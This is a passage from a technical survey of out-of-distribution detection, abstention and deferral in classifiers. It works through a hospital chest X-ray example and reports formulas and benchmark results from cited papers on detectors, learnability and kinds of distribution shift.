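| Probability of being OOD | 1% | 25% |

Both films score 0.36, which is above 0.3, so the system refuses both. If only 1 percent of films were OOD, the weight on $g$ would fall to 1/99 and film B's score would fall to 0.05. The system would then accept film B, even though the film and the detector's output would be the same.

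The combined score is enough for deciding whether to refuse a film, but not for deciding where to send it next. Films A and B both score 0.36, so a system that keeps only the score has to send them to the same place. Film A is almost certainly an ordinary film that is hard to read, and a specialist in the known diseases can help with it. Film B looks easy to read if it is ordinary, but it has a 25 percent chance of being OOD. Suppose the hospital can send refused films either to the specialist or to a queue where developers look for new classes. The queue has the losses of refusal used so far, 0.3 for an ID film and 0 for an OOD film. The specialist has a loss of 0.1 on ID films and 0.8 on OOD films, because the specialist tends to read a new disease as a known one. The queue is then better for any film with more than a 20 percent chance of being OOD. Film A should therefore go to the specialist,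 with a loss of 0.11 instead of 0.30, and film B to the queue, with a loss of 0.22 instead of 0.28.

### What the likelihood ratio leaves out

Even a system that knows both $r$ and $g$ is missing something. Franc and colleagues give OOD inputs no correct label, so in their model any answer to one costs $e_2$. This is right for unseen diseases, but not for ordinary lungs on a new scanner, where the model's answer may well be correct. The derivation extends easily to several kinds of OOD input. If kind $k$ has its own share $\pi_k$, likelihood ratio $g_k$ and costs, accepting is better when

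$$r(x)+\sum_k (e_{2,k}-e_{3,k})\,\frac{\pi_k}{1-\pi}\,g_k(x)<e_1$$

Suppose a film has $r=0.1$ and is as likely to be OOD as ID. If all OOD films show an unseen disease, the costs used above give a score of 1.1, and the system should refuse. If they all come from a new scanner on which the model is wrong 5 percent of the time, answering one costs 0.05 and refusing it costs 0.3, because a radiologist reads an ordinary film unnecessarily. The new term is then −0.25, the score is −0.15, and the system should accept. For a harmless shift, a higher likelihood ratio is a reason to accept. If a detector reports one ratio for all unfamiliar films, the system has no way to choose the sign of the new term.

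Heng and Soh avoid this problem by sorting inputs by whether the model gets them right rather than by where they come from. They treat abstention as a test between two hypotheses, that the prediction is correct and that it is wrong. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best score for this test is the ratio $p_c(x)/p_w(x)$, where $p_c$ is the density of inputs that the model classifies correctly and $p_w$ is the density of those it gets wrong. Both densities cover ID and shifted inputs. New-scanner films that the model reads correctly count towards $p_c$, and films of the unseen disease count towards $p_w$.

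This score is optimal for accepting or abstaining when all errors are equally bad and all refusals are equally bad. But engineers still have to estimate $p_w$ for inputs they have not seen. One method Heng and Soh propose measures an input's Mahalanobis distance to the training inputs the classifier got right and to those it got wrong, then compares the two distances. The method works to the extent that errors in deployment resemble errors in training. This resemblance is more plausible for covariate shift, which their experiments focus on, than for a disease the developers have never seen.

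### Testing the combination

Since costs are hard to state in common units, Franc and colleagues also solve two versions of the problem without $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$. In one, the system minimises selective risk while accepting at least a given share of ID inputs and at most a given share of OOD inputs. The other limits the share of accepted inputs that are OOD. In both, the best score again has the form $r(x)+\mu\,g(x)$, with a weight $\mu$ that depends on the limits. The likelihood ratio $g$ alone is the best score for separating ID from OOD inputs, which is the usual standard for a detector, but it ranks inputs wrongly for this task unless the classifier's errors don't matter.

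They illustrate this with inputs that are single numbers. Three known classes follow bell curves centred at −1, 1 and 3, and the OOD inputs form a narrow peak at 3, in the middle of the third class, where the classifier's confidence is fairly high. The distributions are known exactly, so $r$ and $g$ contain no estimation error. The system must accept at least 70 percent of ID inputs and at most 20 percent of OOD inputs.

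| Score | Error on accepted ID inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| $g$ only | 15.7% | 0.88 |
| $r+0.2\,g$ | 14.3% | 0.86 |
| $r$ only | Cannot meet the limits | 0.76 |
| $r$ and $g$, weight chosen for the limits | 13.3% | 0.88 |

The score with a fixed weight of 0.2 makes fewer errors than $g$ alone but has a lower AUROC, so a researcher who chose between them by AUROC would pick the one that makes more errors.

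The gain in the same paper is much smaller on real images. The ID data were CIFAR-10, and the OOD data were pictures from CIFAR-100, a similar set with other classes. The error on accepted ID images was 0.676 percent with softmax, 0.665 percent with a nearest-neighbour detector, and 0.652 percent with the two combined. Another combination did no better than softmax alone. These differences are a couple of images in ten thousand, on a benchmark where the classifier rarely errs, so they are weak evidence about harder problems.

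An earlier method, SIRC (Softmax Information Retaining Combination), also combines two scores. Xia and Bouganis designed it as a heuristic, before anyone had derived the optimal rule for their problem. It multiplies instead of adding. With the softmax probability as the first score and an OOD score $s_2$ that is high for familiar inputs, the system refuses when

$$\big(1-s_{\text{MSP}}(x)\big)\Big(1+e^{-b\,(s_2(x)-a)}\Big)$$

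is above a threshold. Engineers set the constants $a$ and $b$ from the mean and spread of $s_2$ on ID data, so they need no OOD examples. But if the classifier is completely confident, the first factor is zero, and the system accepts the input however unfamiliar it is. The additive rule has no such gap, because a large enough $g$ leads to refusal on its own.

Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derive essentially the same additive rule from a limit on how many inputs the system may refuse. They also prove that softmax confidence can be arbitrarily bad at detecting an unseen class. Suppose a classifier is trained to recognize two diseases, and for a certain group of films the two are always equally likely. Its top probability is then 0.5 on every film in the group, whether the chance of a third, unseen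 disease is 1 percent or 99 percent, because softmax divides all the probability among the known classes.

Their first practical method needs only ID data. It inserts existing confidence and OOD scores into the optimal formula in place of the true quantities. The extra loss compared with the optimal rule is at most proportional to the errors in the two estimates, so it matters how closely the OOD score approximates the likelihood ratio, not only how well it ranks inputs.

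Narasimhan and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, with eight OOD datasets. They measured the combined loss averaged over all rates of abstention, where lower is better. One OOD score they used was based on the part of the features that the main directions of the training data do not explain. With this score, the method had clear gains on five datasets but did worse than softmax alone on the other three. On ImageNet-O, for example, its loss was 0.378, compared with 0.325 for softmax.

 

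### What training data leaves open

Better engineering can't remove the cause of these failures, because the ratio $g$ depends on the OOD distribution and ID training data contains no information about that distribution. Film B had $r=0.02$ and $g=3.06$. The same training films are also consistent with OOD films never looking like B, in which case $g=0$ and the system should accept B. An algorithm that receives only those films has to produce the same rule in both cases, so its rule is wrong in one of them.

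Fang, Li and colleagues prove theorems about this in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022). They call OOD detection learnable if some algorithm, given only ID data, approaches the lowest possible risk as the amount of data grows, for every pair of ID and OOD distributions under consideration. No algorithm can do this if all pairs are possible, except in the trivial case where there is nothing to choose. Under certain conditions, learning can still be impossible even if ID and OOD inputs never overlap. Their extended paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves similar results for detectors evaluated by AUROC.

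The theorems rule out a detector that works everywhere, but not one that works under known conditions. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that detection becomes learnable if a minimum distance separates the ID inputs from the OOD ones, or if the two don't overlap and one of the densities is smooth enough. The amount of data needed may then depend on the distributions. A cat photo among X-rays plausibly meets the distance condition, but an X-ray showing an unseen disease that resembles a known one may not.

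In *SCOD*, Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024) extend the negative result to the task of refusing both OOD inputs and inputs the model is likely to get wrong. Without assumptions about the distributions, no algorithm can learn the best rule from ID data alone if it has at least two selection rules to choose from.

### Learning from deployment inputs

Unlabelled inputs from deployment get round these theorems because they contain some of the missing information. If a share $\pi'$ of the recorded inputs is OOD, then

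$$\frac{p_{\text{deployed}}(x)}{p_{\text{ID}}(x)}=(1-\pi')+\pi'\,g(x)$$

Engineers can estimate the left side by training a classifier to tell recorded inputs, which need no labels, from training inputs. POSCOD, the method Franc and colleagues propose in *SCOD*, does this with a modified logistic function that estimates $\pi'$ at the same time. It takes $r$ from the ordinary classifier's softmax output, adds the weighted estimate of $g$, and sets the threshold so that a chosen share of ID inputs passes.

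They tested POSCOD with ImageNet as the ID data and a recorded sample that was half OOD. The table gives, as a percentage, the area under a curve that combines errors on accepted ID images with the share of OOD images accepted. Lower values are better.

| OOD images | Softmax alone | Best method without deployment data | Estimated $g$ alone | POSCOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 17.47 | 16.99 | 14.25 | 6.37 |
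| NINCO | 13.59 | 12.96 | 16.67 | 7.44 |
| iNaturalist | 9.35 | 6.76 | 12.70 | 4.16 |
| Textures | 12.15 | 6.95 | 13.19 | 4.38 |
| OpenImage-O | 11.05 | 8.66 | 15.65 | 6.48 |

On four of the five datasets, the estimated ratio alone did worse than softmax, even though it was learned from the right kind of OOD images. In most cases, adding the two gave roughly half the loss of the better one alone. These results support the two-part rule much more strongly than the CIFAR-10 results do.

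The test favoured POSCOD because the recorded OOD images came from the same datasets as the test images. Narasimhan and colleagues tested a second method that also learns from recorded inputs, both with and without this match. When the OOD images in training and testing came from the same source, this method had the lowest loss on five of seven datasets. When they came from different sources, it was best in only three of ten comparisons, and their method that uses no OOD data was best in the other seven. Recorded inputs help with shifts that have already occurred, so they do not help the first patients with a new disease.

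Deployment data also doesn't show what kind of shift has occurred. The hospital's January intake, with pneumonia up from 5 to 15 percent, has the same distribution as a mix of 89.5 percent ordinary intake and 10.5 percent extra pneumonia films. A method that looks for an added OOD component would take the extra films to be that component, assign pneumonia films a high $g$ and tend to refuse them, although the model only needs recalibrating.

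### Deferring to someone who may also be wrong

Chow's rule gives abstention a fixed cost. When the system defers, the cost depends on how well the second decision maker handles this particular input. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that if all errors cost the same and consulting the expert is free, the system should defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model:

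$$\max_y p(y\mid x)\le P(M=Y\mid x)$$

Here $M$ is the expert's answer and $Y$ is the correct label. If deferring has the same cost for every input, the problem reduces to the one Chow solved. More generally, the cost can combine the expert's errors with a charge for consulting them, as in *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024).

The same logic applies to cascades, in which a small model passes some inputs to a larger and slower one. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, prove that if using the second model costs $c$, the system should defer when

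$$P(\text{second model right}\mid x)-P(\text{first model right}\mid x)>c$$

Suppose $c$ is 0.05. On one film the first model has a 55 percent chance of being right and the second 57 percent. On another film the chances are 80 and 97 percent. The system should defer only the second film, although the first model is more confident about it. No threshold on the first model's confidence can produce this result.

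The first model's confidence is enough to decide when to defer if it ranks inputs in the same order as the difference in accuracy between the two models does. This happens, for example, when the second model is equally accurate on every input. Jitkrittum and colleagues tested this by pairing a general ImageNet classifier with a larger model trained on all the dog pictures and a varying share of the rest. When the larger model had been trained on all the other pictures too, the first model's confidence worked about as well as comparing both models' confidence. When it had been trained on only 2 or 4 percent of them, comparing the two was clearly better, because deferral based on the first model's confidence sent the larger model non-dog pictures that it classified badly.

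A cascade is meant to avoid running the second model on every input, so it has to decide when to defer without running that model. Jitkrittum and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict, from the first model's probabilities, where the second would do better. This worked better than using the first model's confidence alone with the dog specialist, with randomly mislabelled classes, and when classes that were rare in training became common in testing (a prevalence shift). Under the prevalence shift, the larger second model did better on the rare classes, and the network learned to defer them. But in one dog experiment the network overfitted its training data and failed on new images. Jitkrittum and colleagues leave deferral with OOD inputs to future work.

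To train a system to defer to human experts, engineers need records of what the experts decided. Mozannar and Sontag add a "defer" output to the classifier and train it on examples that include the expert's answer. The training loss rewards the correct label on every example, and also rewards deferral where the expert was right. Training the classifier and the deferral rule together lets a model with limited capacity use that capacity on the cases the expert gets wrong. The expert may also have information that the model lacks, such as a patient's history, so the model's input may not be enough to predict which cases the expert will get right.

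Recent work relaxes the assumption of one fixed expert. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) considers experts who change over time, and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites extensions to several experts at once, to missing expert annotations and to changing time series.

Combining deferral with OOD inputs requires one more change to the rule. The fixed costs of refusal, $e_1$ and $e_3$, become the second decision maker's expected losses on this input if it is ID, $d_{\text{ID}}(x)$, and if it is OOD, $d_{\text{OOD}}(x)$. The system should keep the model's answer when

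$$r(x)+\big(e_2-d_{\text{OOD}}(x)\big)\,\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,g(x)<d_{\text{ID}}(x)$$

Film B has a 25 percent chance of showing an unseen disease, and accepting the model's answer has an expected loss of 0.27. If a radiologist has a loss of 0.1 on ordinary films and 0.2 on films of the new disease, including the time spent, deferring to the radiologist lowers the expected loss to 0.13. The hospital might instead defer to a larger model that has a loss of 0.06 on ordinary films and 1.05 on the new disease, including the cost of running it. The expected loss would then rise from 0.27 to 0.31, because the larger model uses the same list of labels, which doesn't include the new disease.

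## Experiments on what the scores respond to

The optimal rules for abstaining and deferring use the likelihood ratio $g(x)$. Detectors fitted only to in-distribution (ID) data have to replace it with something they can compute, such as the softmax probability or a distance between features. To test what these substitutes measure, researchers vary one property of the test images, keep the rest as similar as they can, and record how the scores change. The scores depend on which features the classifier learned and on the general look of an image, often more than on whether the image shows a new class.

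### Features the classifier had no reason to learn

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that detectors built on a classifier measure the wrong quantity. Feature-based scores, such as the Mahalanobis distance, measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training images. Logit-based scores, such as the softmax probability or the energy, measure how unsure the classifier is about which known label to assign. Neither type measures the probability that the input comes from another distribution. The paper supports much of this argument with experiments.

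In one experiment, Li and colleagues trained a network to classify airplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10, which it did with 95 percent accuracy. They then gave it pictures of dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', because a network can separate cats from vehicles without learning anything that separates cats from dogs. The Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. Confidence can fail in the same way. A small network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

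The hospital's classifier could make the same mistake. If the new disease casts the same shadows that distinguish pneumonia from clear lungs, its X-rays may have the features of ordinary pneumonia and be scored as familiar.

Logit-based scores are also unreliable on some familiar images. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a good classifier should be unsure which label to give. When Li and colleagues compared these photographs with images of new classes, logit-based scores separated the two with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Across 14 models and three out-of-distribution datasets, a softmax threshold that accepted 95 percent of in-distribution images also accepted 66.5 percent of out-of-distribution images.

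A similar result for text is harder to interpret. The model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. With the threshold set to accept 95 percent of ID pairs, the detector also accepted at least 95 percent of pairs from SNLI, a dataset written from image captions. Li and colleagues count this as a detection failure. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so the model could still label its pairs correctly, and accepting them could be the correct treatment.

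### How much a better detector could gain

A score might do badly because the features lack the necessary information or because the formula uses them poorly. To separate these causes, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that receives the features of both ID and OOD images, with labels saying which is which. They treat its AUROC on held-out images as the best that any feature-based detector could achieve. They also computed the Mahalanobis distance using only the 32, 64, 128 or 256 principal components (the main directions of variation) that worked best for each OOD dataset. If $A$ stands for AUROC, the error of the ordinary Mahalanobis distance then splits into three parts:

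$$1-A_{\text{all}}=\underbrace{(1-A_{\text{oracle}})}_{\text{indistinguishable features}}+\underbrace{(A_{\text{selected}}-A_{\text{all}})}_{\text{irrelevant features}}+\underbrace{(A_{\text{oracle}}-A_{\text{selected}})}_{\text{other}}$$

Selecting components raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average across four ImageNet models. For the two vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. But the selection requires OOD examples and doesn't transfer to other kinds of OOD data. The 32 components that helped one transformer detect new classes in ImageNet-OOD, a dataset chosen to resemble ImageNet, made it worse at detecting textures and wildlife photographs.

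A detector can in principle outperform a linear oracle. If ID features cluster around zero and OOD features lie equally far away on both sides, a distance score separates them perfectly, but no linear classifier can. In practice, the oracle seems to be a fair stand-in for an upper bound. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, fitted a linear score and a neural network to the features of ImageNet classifiers, with access to the OOD dataset. The linear score reached 98.9 percent AUROC and the network 99.1.

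For their main result, Lee and Kang examined what such a fit learns. They tested each score once after fitting it to other images from the same OOD dataset, and once after fitting it only to different OOD datasets. For comparison, they used a distance-based score that was not tuned on OOD data.

| AUROC, in percent | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear score fitted to the same OOD dataset | 98.9 | 94.5 |
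| Linear score fitted to other OOD datasets | 91.7 | 74.7 |
| Distance-based score, no OOD data | 89.1 | 80.8 |

When the test dataset was new, the fitted linear score lost about three quarters of its advantage on ImageNet and fell below the untuned score on CIFAR-100. It had mostly learned to recognize a particular dataset. Engineers therefore can't expect a better formula to close the gap between an ordinary detector and the oracle. The result also means that features carry information about which source an unfamiliar image comes from, and that a single score discards this information.

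Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, reports another instance of the gap that Li and colleagues found, using a different detector, which measures how a network's internal representation changes when parts of the network are switched off. In 19 settings covering seven datasets, a linear classifier given OOD labels separated ID from OOD inputs with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00. No detector without those labels closed the gap.

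### Why the usual remedies fall short

Ensembles train several networks and treat their disagreement as a sign of unfamiliarity. Bayesian methods similarly estimate how uncertain the model's parameters are. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty shrinks as ID data accumulates, while OOD inputs remain as common as before. When they fitted a Bayesian linear layer to fixed image features, OOD detection got worse as the training set grew and approached that of a single model. The argument is weaker for full networks because, even with unlimited data, many parameter settings can agree on every ID image and still disagree elsewhere, although they are not guaranteed to disagree on the OOD inputs that matter.

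Larger models reduce the problem but do not remove it. At the threshold that accepts 95 percent of ID images, softmax accepted 77 percent of ImageNet-OOD images with a ResNet-50, a common mid-sized network, and 56 percent with a very large network pretrained on internet images. Indistinguishable features still caused more than 5 percent error with the large network. Some gains from pretraining occurred because the models had already trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that ImageNet-OOD comes from. AUROC jumped for those models.

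Outlier exposure trains a classifier to give every class equal probability on a set of outlier images. In tests on CIFAR-10, this improved the detection of most new classes, but not of handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers. It also lowered accuracy by more than 10 percent on known classes with a changed appearance. A hospital that used this method could detect new diseases more often but misread more films from a new scanner.

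Adding an explicit "other" class has a related limitation. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It put bottles and cans in the "other" class but often failed to put hamsters and mice there, which are closer to the known classes.

### New classes or new appearances

Most tests of new-class detection take the OOD images from a different source, so the class and the look of the image change together, and a detector can do well by responding to the look alone. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) built the *ImageNet-OOD* dataset to avoid this. They took 31,807 images of 637 classes from ImageNet-21K, which also includes the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes. They excluded any class that contains a known class or belongs to one, such as frozen desserts when ice cream is a known class. They also excluded living things,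 whose categories overlap in confusing ways, and checked the remaining classes by hand.

The next experiment tested nine detectors on 13 networks. The table gives the AUROC for separating new classes from four sets of images, all of known classes. The ViM score combines the logits with the part of the features that lies outside the training data's main directions.

| Known classes shown as | Softmax | Energy | Mahalanobis | ViM |
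|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 0.798 | 0.799 | 0.648 | 0.798 |
| Corrupted photographs | 0.555 | 0.515 | 0.436 | 0.464 |
| Artistic renditions | 0.480 | 0.389 | 0.378 | 0.359 |
| Sketches | 0.464 | 0.399 | 0.307 | 0.318 |

Values below 0.5 mean that the detector usually ranks a sketch of a known object as more unfamiliar than a photograph of a new one. A hospital that used such a detector to allocate limited radiologist hours would review films from new scanners before films showing an unseen disease. The newer scores did worse than softmax here, and their advantage on new classes nearly vanished. One beat softmax by 5.5 points on an older dataset from another source, but no detector beat it by a full point on ImageNet-OOD.

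Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky tested whether sketches are easier to detect than the new classes only because they are further from the training images. Using a separate network trained without labels on other photographs, they measured each image's distance from its nearest ImageNet neighbours, then divided the artistic renditions and the new classes into 100 groups each by that distance. At equal distance, energy, ViM and a third recent score still detected the renditions better than the new classes. The matching depends on how well that network measures similarity, but the result makes a simple difference in distance an unlikely explanation.

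A classifier labeled a photograph of an ostrich correctly with almost 100 percent confidence, and every score tested ranked the photograph as more familiar than 99 percent of the ImageNet-OOD images. When Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky zoomed in on the photograph, the prediction stayed the same and confidence fell only to 98 percent, so accepting the answer was right both before and after the zoom. The softmax score still ranked the zoomed image as more familiar than 95.3 percent of the OOD images, but that share fell to 83.7 percent under the energy score and 61.6 percent under ViM.

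Some of this sensitivity doesn't come from training. In five untrained networks with random weights, detectors rated blurred photographs as unfamiliar and noisy ones as familiar. They detected new classes no better than chance.

Scores can also depend on how closely an unfamiliar object resembles the part of the image that the classifier uses. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 40 detectors, mostly on photographs of skin lesions with ink marks or colour charts in view. Most detectors were better at detecting these objects when their colour was close to the lesions' colour. For the Mahalanobis distance, AUROC was 31.5 percent higher for red ink than for black ink.

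To test the cause, Anthony and colleagues trained models to recognize enlarged hearts, which appear bright on chest X-rays, and added small squares to the test X-rays. The Mahalanobis distance detected bright squares better than dark ones. When they darkened the hearts in all the training X-rays and trained new models, it detected dark squares better. They suggest that colour changes shift features in directions that already vary a lot in the training data, and that the Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to those directions. Black ink was harder to detect than red, but it still lowered the skin classifier's accuracy by 9 points.

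### Detectors on five kinds of shift

Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023) tested a wider range of shifts in *Expecting The Unexpected*. Their benchmark, BROAD, has twelve datasets covering five kinds of shift: new classes, adversarial attacks (small changes designed to cause errors), computer-generated images, corruptions such as blur and snow, and photographs with several known objects. They chose methods that need no OOD training data, though earlier researchers had designed many of them to detect new classes. The table gives AUROC with a vision transformer.

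| Score | New classes | Attacks | Generated | Corruptions | Several objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Energy | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.26 |
| Mixture of eight scores | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.73 |

No single score worked well on every kind of input. The Mahalanobis distance averaged over all layers was the best single score for attacks and corruptions, but it ranked most photographs with several objects as more familiar than ordinary ones. Results also depended on the network. The last-layer Mahalanobis distance had the best average of any single score with the transformer, but the third-worst with a ResNet-50.

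BROAD's new classes come from three older datasets that Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky criticize, two for using images from other sources and one for including images of known classes. Part of the success on new classes may therefore come from the look of the images, which could help explain why the high values seem to conflict with the ImageNet-OOD results.

The last row of the table shows a remedy that Guille-Escuret and colleagues propose. They fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the joint values of several scores on correctly classified ID images. The mixture flags an input as unfamiliar if its combination of scores is improbable, even if each score looks normal. The average AUROC rose from 0.776 for the best single score to 0.844 with the transformer, but only from 0.719 to 0.739 with the ResNet-50. However, the mixture combines the scores into one number, so a blurred image and an attacked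 one can again receive the same value. Other researchers keep the scores separate and try to identify the kind of shift from them.

### The case for detectors as reliability checks

*OOD Detectors Are Best Used Runtime Verifiers, Not Semantic Shift Classifiers*, another position paper, argues that judging these detectors by how well they find new classes understates their value. It proposes using them to catch subtle changes in appearance that reduce accuracy. On this view, the sensitivity that the ImageNet-OOD experiments exposed is useful. It reasons that a detector measures how much support an input has in the training data, and that a network cannot predict reliably without such support. In a case study on outlining polyps in medical images, using detectors this way reduced the expected cost per patient by more than 40 percent.

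The cost result is a good reason to take the proposal seriously, but the argument behind it is too strong. Several detectors scored the zoomed ostrich as less familiar, but the classifier still labelled it correctly. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the dogs had no support in the training data but were scored as familiar. Li and colleagues also point out that engineers design networks to ignore harmless changes of appearance. The better a network does this, the less its outputs can reveal that such a change has occurred.

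Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems*, show what a detector needs alongside it to serve as a reliability check. They first correct the share of flagged inputs, $f$, for the detector's own errors. If the detector flags a share $t$ of OOD inputs and a share $u$ of ID inputs, the estimated share of OOD inputs is

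$$\hat p=\frac{f-u}{t-u}$$

They then combine this estimate, $\hat p$, with the model's accuracy on in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs, $a_{\text{ID}}$ and $a_{\text{OOD}}$, to estimate overall accuracy as $(1-\hat p)\,a_{\text{ID}}+\hat p\,a_{\text{OOD}}$. Engineers can also attach a cost to each outcome, including false alarms. In simulated deployments on five datasets, the accuracy estimates had an average error between 0.02 and 0.1.

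Suppose a hospital's detector flags 90 percent of OOD films and 5 percent of ID films, and one day it flags 13.5 percent of all films. From these rates, the hospital can estimate that 10 percent of that day's films are OOD. If the model is right on 95 percent of ID films and 70 percent of OOD films, its overall accuracy is 92.5 percent. If it is instead right on 94 percent of OOD films, its overall accuracy is 94.9 percent. The flags are the same in both cases, so the hospital needs labelled examples of the shift to know which figure applies.

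The detection rate $t$ also varies with the kind of shift, as BROAD's results imply. If the detector catches only half of the films affected by a new shift, the method estimates a true OOD share of 10 percent as 5.3 percent. The method is therefore most trustworthy for shifts whose detection rate engineers have already measured.

### What constructed shifts can show

In all these experiments, the researchers chose or built the shifts, which makes it possible to identify causes. Anthony and colleagues recoloured the same colour charts and found that detection changed, so other differences between the photographs could not explain the result. Guille-Escuret and colleagues worried that their photographs with several objects differed from ImageNet in other ways, so they collected similar photographs showing only one known class. Every detector scored close to chance on these, which suggests that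 the detectors were responding to the additional objects.

Constructed shifts are much less informative about the inputs a deployed system will receive. BROAD uses corruptions at maximum severity and weights all five kinds of shift equally in its averages. A hospital may see many slightly blurred films and almost no adversarial attacks, so the detector with the best average on BROAD may not be the best one for that hospital.

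Mistakes in building a benchmark can also reverse a result. Balachandran measured an AUROC of 0.326, well below chance, on a set of scanned documents. The supposedly new class was memos, but the data used to train the classifier and fit the detector also contained memos, so the detector correctly scored them as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos from the training data and retrained the model, AUROC rose to 0.911. A check for the same mistake in 24 standard pairs of datasets flagged only one pair, which is hard but does not contain the mistake, so the error is probably not common in published benchmarks.

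Anyone who builds a benchmark, however carefully, has to decide what counts as a new class. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky give the example of a classifier trained on dogs and vehicles that receives a cat. The cat is a semantic shift if the first class means "dog", but if the class in effect means "animal", the cat is a covariate shift and the classifier is right to assign it to that class. The same ambiguity affects the experiment in which dogs passed as cats. An app that sorts photographs into animals and vehicles can accept the dog without harm, but a vet's system that identifies species should refuse it, even though the image and its score are the same.

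## Experiments on telling kinds of shift apart

In the BROAD benchmark, one version of the Mahalanobis distance was best at detecting corrupted images and another at detecting new classes. If different scores respond to different shifts, a system could keep the scores separate and work out the kind of shift from their combination. Early experiments compared two scores at a time, and later ones classified long vectors of measurements.

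### Two scores for two kinds

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) divides the features of a text into semantic features, which depend on the label, and background features, which don't. In a positive review, the word "best" is a semantic feature, while whether the review is about a film or a book is a background feature. A change in the background features alone is a covariate shift.

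They compared the softmax probability with perplexity, which measures how improbable the words of a text are, on average, under a language model trained on ID texts. If the background features $x_b$ are independent of the label and of the semantic features $x_s$, then

$$p(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p(x_b\mid y)\,p(x_s\mid y)\,p(y)\;\propto\;p(x_s\mid y)\,p(y)$$

The background term is the same for every label, so it cancels, and a change of background can't affect a perfect classifier's confidence. The probability of the text, however, depends on both parts. Results on real texts mostly fit this reasoning. The table gives AUROC, in percent, for five of the 14 pairs of datasets.

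| Training texts | Unfamiliar texts | Shift | Perplexity | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News on five topics | News on other topics | Semantic | 60.2 | 78.9 |
| Four encyclopedia classes | Other encyclopedia classes | Semantic | 75.4 | 88.8 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Reviews of businesses (Yelp) | Background | 98.7 | 57.5 |
| Sentence pairs from captions (SNLI) | Sentence pairs from many genres (MNLI) | Background | 96.7 | 75.6 |
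| Sentence pairs from many genres (MNLI) | Sentence pairs from another source (RTE) | Background | 68.0 | 76.5 |

Arora and colleagues measured how well each score separates unfamiliar texts from familiar ones, which is a different task from identifying the kind of shift. Perplexity did better on 11 of the 12 background pairs. Softmax did better on both semantic pairs, but two pairs are weak evidence that it is better for semantic shift in general. Each score also responds somewhat to the other kind of shift, so high perplexity alone doesn't show which kind has occurred.

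Tian, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Confidence Calibration*, looked for a similar pair of scores in image classifiers. What they call concept shift is semantic shift. Let $f$ be the network's features for an image, $w_k$ the weights for class $k$, and $\theta_k$ the angle between the two. The logit $z_k$ is then $\|f\|\,\|w_k\|\cos\theta_k$, and the gap between the largest logit and the average over $K$ classes splits into two factors:

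$$\max_k z_k-\frac1K\sum_k z_k=\|f\|\;\Big(\max_k\|w_k\|\cos\theta_k-\frac1K\sum_k\|w_k\|\cos\theta_k\Big)$$

Tian and colleagues use the first factor, the length of the feature vector, as a score for covariate shift, because they expect weaker activations on images whose appearance has changed. They use the second factor, which depends on angles, for semantic shift, because no known class should match an image of a new class much better than the other known classes do. They also modified the network to make both factors more sensitive. With CIFAR-10 as training data, the AUROC, in percent, was as follows.

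| Unfamiliar images | Shift | Length | Angle | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Covariate | 76.8 | 73.8 | 78.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Semantic | 89.1 | 91.3 | 92.3 |
| House numbers | Both | 99.4 | 98.4 | 99.5 |

Each score was better on its intended shift, but only by two or three points. The gap was much larger when CIFAR-100 was the training set and CIFAR-10 supplied the new classes: the angle scored 79.7 percent and the length 60.7. But in an unmodified network, the angle responded more strongly than the length even to motion blur, so engineers can't assume that the two factors of an ordinary classifier correspond to the two kinds of shift. Tian and colleagues also tested only whether the scores could detect a shift, not whether they could identify its kind, and their best score usually multiplied the two factors into a single number.

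### Measurements from a diffusion model

Jaziri and colleagues, who proved that different shifts can share the same scores, did test naming. Their method, DISC (Diffusion-based Statistical Characterization), relies on a diffusion model trained only on ID images. It treats each new image as follows:

1. Add random noise to the image at several levels, from light to heavy. The experiments used 20 levels for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet.
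2. At each level $\sigma$, let the diffusion model estimate the clean image from the noisy one.
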